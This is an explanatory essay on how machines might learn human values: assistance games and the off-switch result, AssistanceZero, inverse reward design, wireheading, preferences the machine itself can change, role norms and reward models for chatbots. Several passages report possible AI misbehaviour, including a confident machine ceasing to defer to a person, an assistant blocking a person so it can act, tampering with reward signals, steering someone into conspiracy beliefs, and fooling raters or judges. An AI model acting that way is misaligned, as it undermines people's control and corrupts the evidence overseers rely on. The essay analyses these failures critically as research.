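Uncertainty about θ also gives a machine a reason to accept correction. If the machine thinks it might be wrong about its objective, and believes that the person is perfectly rational, it will always let the person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell describes this result in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018).

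Suppose a machine can book Miriam's shot but is unsure whether flu costs her 20 or nothing. The shot is worth 2 to her in the first case and −1 in the second. The machine can make the booking final or let her cancel. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she keeps a worthwhile appointment 88% of the time and a worthless one 27% of the time. The expected value to her is:

| Machine's probability that flu costs 20 | Final booking | A perfect chooser can cancel | Miriam can cancel |
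|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 1.40 | 1.60 | 1.36 |

At 50%, the machine should let her cancel even though she makes mistakes. At 80%, it expects her mistakes to do more harm than its own, so it serves her preferences slightly better by taking the decision away from her.

Hadfield-Menell concludes more generally that a machine that learns about someone over time can be expected to lose its reason to defer, especially if it models the person as irrational. He also reports that a machine whose model contains too few of the things people care about becomes overconfident and disobeys too often. Since nobody can list everything they care about, he argues that machines should listen to people more than their own estimates would justify. Deference has drawbacks, though, as with Clippy, Microsoft Word's paperclip assistant in the 1990s, which always went away when told to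 but offered help so often that it became a joke.

### Assistance games at scale

Researchers had previously solved assistance games only with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) solved one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In this game, a person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and only the person can see the plan. Both players gain 1 point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and lose 1 point for each mistake.

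An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because it didn't know the plan and usually put blocks in the wrong place. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search program uses these predictions to plan ahead.

The researchers compared eight models of human behavior for training an assistant. One assumed that people were close to Boltzmann-rational. It predicted real players' actions badly and built 96% of the house in five minutes, while real players built 42%. Models that only imitated recordings of people predicted actions well but built too slowly. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation with planning.

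With such a model playing the person, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained by imitation, as in the early stages of chatbot training, cut them only to 241. Human participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the one trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. The new assistant also learned from corrections. When a player removed a block from a wall that was too high, it removed the other extra blocks.

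In one experiment with the older method, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the person from acting so that it can do the work itself, a motive it would not have if it shared the whole reward.

The study is good evidence that researchers can solve large assistance games. It gives less support to the normative claim, because the researchers gave each player a plan that anyone could check block by block, and nobody has such a plan for their life. The theory also has gaps. According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), earlier algorithms performed well but had not been proven to reach the best joint behaviour, which is intractable to compute in general even when the players share a goal. The paper proposes learning methods for communication games, a subclass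 of assistance games.

### A written reward function as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that inference is still needed when a person writes the machine's reward function directly, because the written function is only evidence of what that person wants. In their example, an engineer writes rewards for a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on grass and dirt but does not consider lava. When the robot later reaches lava, it follows her rewards literally and drives into it.

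Their method assumes that designers choose rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind. The probability that the engineer writes a particular reward function is proportional to

exp(β × the true return that a robot following it would earn in her test environment)

This is Boltzmann rationality applied to writing a reward function. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each reward function she might have intended. Her tests contained no lava, so a reward function that penalises lava is as compatible with what she wrote as one that doesn't.

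Suppose a programmer thinking only of ordinary winters gives Miriam's booking assistant reward B, which is +2 for the shot and 0 for flu. Reward A, with −1 for the shot and −20 for flu, would have worked equally well in those winters, so the assistant should treat the two as equally likely. If Miriam is immune, booking is worth −1 under A and +2 under B, an average of 0.5, while not booking is worth 0 under both. An assistant that maximised expected reward would therefore book a shot she doesn't need.

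Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot prepare for the worst of the plausible reward functions, which in this case means not booking. In simulations, their robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written rewards literally. This held even when the robot's sensors gave only raw measurements and nobody had defined lava as a category.

This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a giant pot of gold. Another drawback is that the worst case depends on an arbitrary zero point. Adding 3 to every return under A doesn't change anyone's preferences, but the worst result of booking is then 2 and the worst result of not booking is still 0, so the assistant books. The researchers therefore had to choose a reference point, and typical behaviour in the designer's test environment worked best.

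### Maximising a signal or a state of the world

The word "reward" hides a choice that matters a great deal once a machine acts on it. Suppose Miriam wears a device that measures how bad she feels. Its reading is a reward signal. Suppose also that a machine can give her a free drug that stops flu from affecting the reading but does nothing about the illness or its other effects on her life. It can book the shot, or give her the drug and skip the shot:

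| Plan | Expected total of the signal | Expected utility, with flu at −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Book the shot | −2 | −2 |
| Give the drug, skip the shot | 0 | −4 |

A machine that maximises the signal gives her the drug, while one that maximises her utility over states of the world books the flu shot, because a winter with flu lowers that utility by 20 whatever the device reads.

Taking control of a reward signal in this way is called wireheading. In the podcast, Hadfield-Menell connects it with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

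Under the utility reading, a machine may still change how someone feels, since feelings are also states of the world. If pain and fever accounted for 15 of the 20 that Miriam loses from flu, a painkiller that removed both would be worth 15 to her when she was ill, and a machine that maximised her utility would offer it.

Although IRL produces a function of states and actions, it can still fall on the unsafe side of this distinction because the states may include signals. If an observer's model contains the state "Miriam says she is content" and IRL assigns it a positive reward, the machine can earn that reward by changing what she says.

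The same problem arises when people rate an assistant's work. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that raters sometimes give high marks to unhelpful behaviour that fools them, so training on ratings can encourage deception. In an assistance game, the machine's score depends on θ and ratings are only evidence about θ, so a machine that manipulated the ratings would destroy evidence without raising its score. This protection depends on θ staying fixed and on the machine having an accurate model of how people produce ratings.

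### Preferences that change under the machine's influence

Real preferences change, and a machine can cause the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting θ change from step to step, partly in response to what the machine does.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man, Bob. He would rather not see them and rates the first exposure −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure +100. If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, it is 100 behind after one step, level after two and 100 ahead after three, so it will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

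Using only Bob's initial preferences prevents this, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, even changing his mind back if he happens to change it. Serving initial preferences can also make a person miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate it if he lived as one. A machine that served his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

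The difficulty remains even when every inference is correct. Suppose a machine could calm Miriam about illness until her loss from flu fell to only 4. She would then be right to skip the shot, with an expected loss of 0.8. By her old preferences, skipping it has an expected loss of 4 and getting it has a loss of 2. Both sets of numbers describe her accurately, at different times. Adding her preferences to the state, as we did with her promise to her sister, makes the model consistent but doesn't determine which numbers the machine should use.

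Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each:

| What the machine maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Each step, by the person's preferences at that step | Pays the machine to make people easier to satisfy |
| The whole history, by the person's final preferences | Ignores all earlier objections |
| The whole history, by the person's initial preferences | Can lock those preferences in |
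| Each step, by the preferences the person would have had without the machine | Gives up on helping people develop better ones |
| Each step, by current preferences, without altering their natural development | Often permits only inaction |
| The next step only | Limits the machine, and still allows quick influence such as clickbait |
| Everything, by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
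| Only plans that every version of the person likes at least as much as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

The examples are tiny and use invented numbers, so they prove only that each objective can fail, not that it usually will. Carroll and colleagues suspect no simple solution exists, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences count when a person changes.

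### Mistaken wants

Stable preferences can also be poor guides. De Font-Reaulx's smoker wants to smoke only because he thinks it hardly affects his health. A common answer is that the machine should serve informed preferences, which are those the person would have with accurate beliefs. If Miriam thinks the vaccine is useless, being vaccinated has a total value of −1 to her. Her underlying rewards, combined with the true risks, give it a value of +2. On this view, the machine should use her rewards, not her total value. Equating reward with utility tends to blur this difference, which decides whether the machine helps her refuse the shot or tries to get her vaccinated.

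But to override her, the machine must be sure that she has a false belief and not an unusual preference, and her behaviour alone cannot show which she has. Even if the machine is right, she may reasonably object to it booking an appointment she has refused. It can avoid both problems by showing her the evidence and letting her decide, though she may still refuse.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that informed preferences are a partial solution at best. They work when people change their minds because they have learned something. But preferences also change through addiction, drift and deliberate effort, and the new ones are no better informed than the old. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's point that people adapt their preferences to what is available to them. Someone who has never been able to afford a doctor may no longer want one, and a machine that correctly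 inferred this preference and acted on it would leave her without care.

People's choices can also differ from what is good for them. In the cold-water experiment, most students chose to repeat the longer trial, which had caused them more discomfort. A machine would give them the shorter trial only if it aimed for their comfort instead of following their choices.

Inferred reward can also overstate a person's welfare, because people care about more than their own welfare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish preferences about one's own life from preferences about what is best all things considered, and both from the answers a particular method collects. If Miriam has the shot partly to protect her frail father, IRL will count his safety as part of her reward. The inferred function then describes what she wants overall, but overstates what she gains herself.

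### The norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose assistant should not aim at anyone's preferences. They argue that it should follow norms suited to its role, just as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and that the people the assistant affects should negotiate those norms.

On this account, a good assistant is never certain what someone wants. If Miriam is torn between a job abroad and staying near her father, the assistant helps her understand the options and doesn't pretend to know which is better. It lets her values develop without manipulating them, and it respects other people. If she would prefer a forged vaccination certificate to a real shot, a machine that maximised her preferences might forge one, but a good assistant would refuse.

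A defender of preferences could reply that the machine should count everyone's. There is a well-known argument for this by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that the machine does too, and that the machine prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. If people also agree about the probabilities, the machine's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

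U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the theorem doesn't justify any way of comparing one person's utility with another's, and that incomplete preferences violate its assumptions. They also think no machine could compute the best plan for all of humanity, and that no company or government able to build such a machine would have an incentive to make it impartial.

They still accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one consideration against another. Google Maps handles a task of this kind. A general assistant must still learn what the user wants, but they treat this as a separate problem from learning how to help. The assistant uses the inferred reward function as information and follows the norms in deciding what to do with it.

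The proposal has its own problems. "Good assistant" is vague, people disagree about norms, and an assistant that follows a bad norm is no better than one that serves a bad preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves observe that many social norms are oppressive.

### Russell's replies

Russell co-wrote the papers on assistance games, inverse reward design and changing preferences, which contain much of his answer to these objections. He uses the coffee example to respond to the worry that a machine would copy human desires. The machine learns what people want in order to help them get it, and has no desires of its own to satisfy.

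He answers the objection that the inferred function will be wrong by saying that the machine should never treat its estimate as final. This is a strong answer to the Midas problem, since an uncertain machine has a reason to ask before it acts. It is weaker when the machine has become confident and expects people to make mistakes, as the booking example shows.

His principles concern preferences over complete futures, so tampering with a reward signal is not a direct objection to them. A future in which Miriam is ill but a device reports that she is well need not rank highly.

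He has no comparable answer on changing preferences. Carroll and colleagues credit him with the warning that a machine built to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. The paper he wrote with them offers no full solution. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, he also acknowledges the problems of antisocial preferences and of combining many people's preferences.

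A supporter of Russell could accept norms for assistants and still keep preferences as the ultimate standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves separate the rule a machine follows from the standard for judging that rule. The supporter could then say that an assistant should refuse to forge certificates because a world where assistants refuse satisfies people's preferences better.

### Reward models for language models

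Developers fit reward models to people's comparisons of replies, then use them to train chatbots. This practice carries over the assumption that a reward function represents what people want. One doubt about this, among others, is whether the models' scores are rewards or advantages.

Raters usually answer a specific question, such as how well a reply follows the instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these judgements of "goodness-of-a-kind". A rater can judge a recipe excellent without wanting to cook it, so the score measures how well a reply meets a standard, not how much it adds to the rater's utility. They conclude that training on these scores teaches norms for a role, although developers describe it as alignment with preferences.

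Developers also pool comparisons from many raters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that this pooling is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its place in every voter's ranking. The resulting function may not be any single rater's utility function.

Raters also judge a reply after it has affected them. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare this training with maximising a person's final preferences, and think this may help explain why chatbots flatter people or hide information from them.

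Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in an assistance game instead. One language model would play a person with a hidden task, the assistant would try to help over a whole conversation, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would gain from asking questions but not from fooling the simulated user. It could still gain from fooling the judge, and the training would transfer only if the simulated user behaved like real people.

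### Recovering what a language model was trained for

Researchers also use IRL to infer from a language model's replies what its developers trained it to do. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning from Failures* on small models with 135 to 410 million parameters. They trained the models to avoid toxic language, using a known classifier as the reward. For each model family, they then collected 20,000 pairs of replies, each with one reply from before the training and one from after, and looked for a reward function that scored the later replies higher.

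Many reward functions can fit the same data. Patel and colleagues narrowed the choice by concentrating on "failures", the pairs of replies that the current function ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Their method requires a larger gap between the two scores in these pairs, which rules out some functions that standard IRL would allow. But this makes the inferred reward more accurate only if the true reward also separates those replies clearly. The researchers acknowledge that the method may mistake a real near-tie for an error.

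They then went back to a model that had not yet been trained against toxic language and fine-tuned it with the recovered rewards. About 6% of its replies were toxic, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward. They also measured how well each function told toxic text from harmless text, where 1 is perfect, and how far its scores were from the true ones:

| Maximum entropy method | Telling toxic from harmless | Distance from true reward |
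|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failures found partly with true labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failures found without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The bottom row has the best predictions but the least accurate reward function. (The paper's text reports the smallest distance for this version, but its table contradicts this.) An auditor without access to the true reward would see only the good predictions and could not tell that the recovered function was less accurate.

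This case is easier than Miriam's in one respect. The developers did use a numerical reward, so there is a correct answer to recover. But that reward is a fact about the model's training, and finding it doesn't show that the trained model represents it or pursues it in new situations.

### Values in words

Developers also state values in ordinary language. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The document now lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

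This is closer to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' norms for an assistant than to a utility function. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A score for Miriam's satisfaction would not measure that, because a machine could satisfy her while making every decision for her.

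A model must still infer what people intend and prefer, and a new part of the document explains how it should use conversations, memories and other context to do so. IRL addresses the same problem, though here the evidence includes words as well as actions. If a model infers from Miriam's cancelled appointment that she is indifferent to flu, it will serve her badly no matter how well OpenAI has described faithfulness.

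A model also has to learn to act on written values. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Model Spec and that it is exploring new training methods. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version close to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of its examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Miriam's refusal of a vaccine she wrongly thinks useless is a hard case, because care for her health is a reason to keep trying to persuade her, while respect for her agency is a reason to stop.
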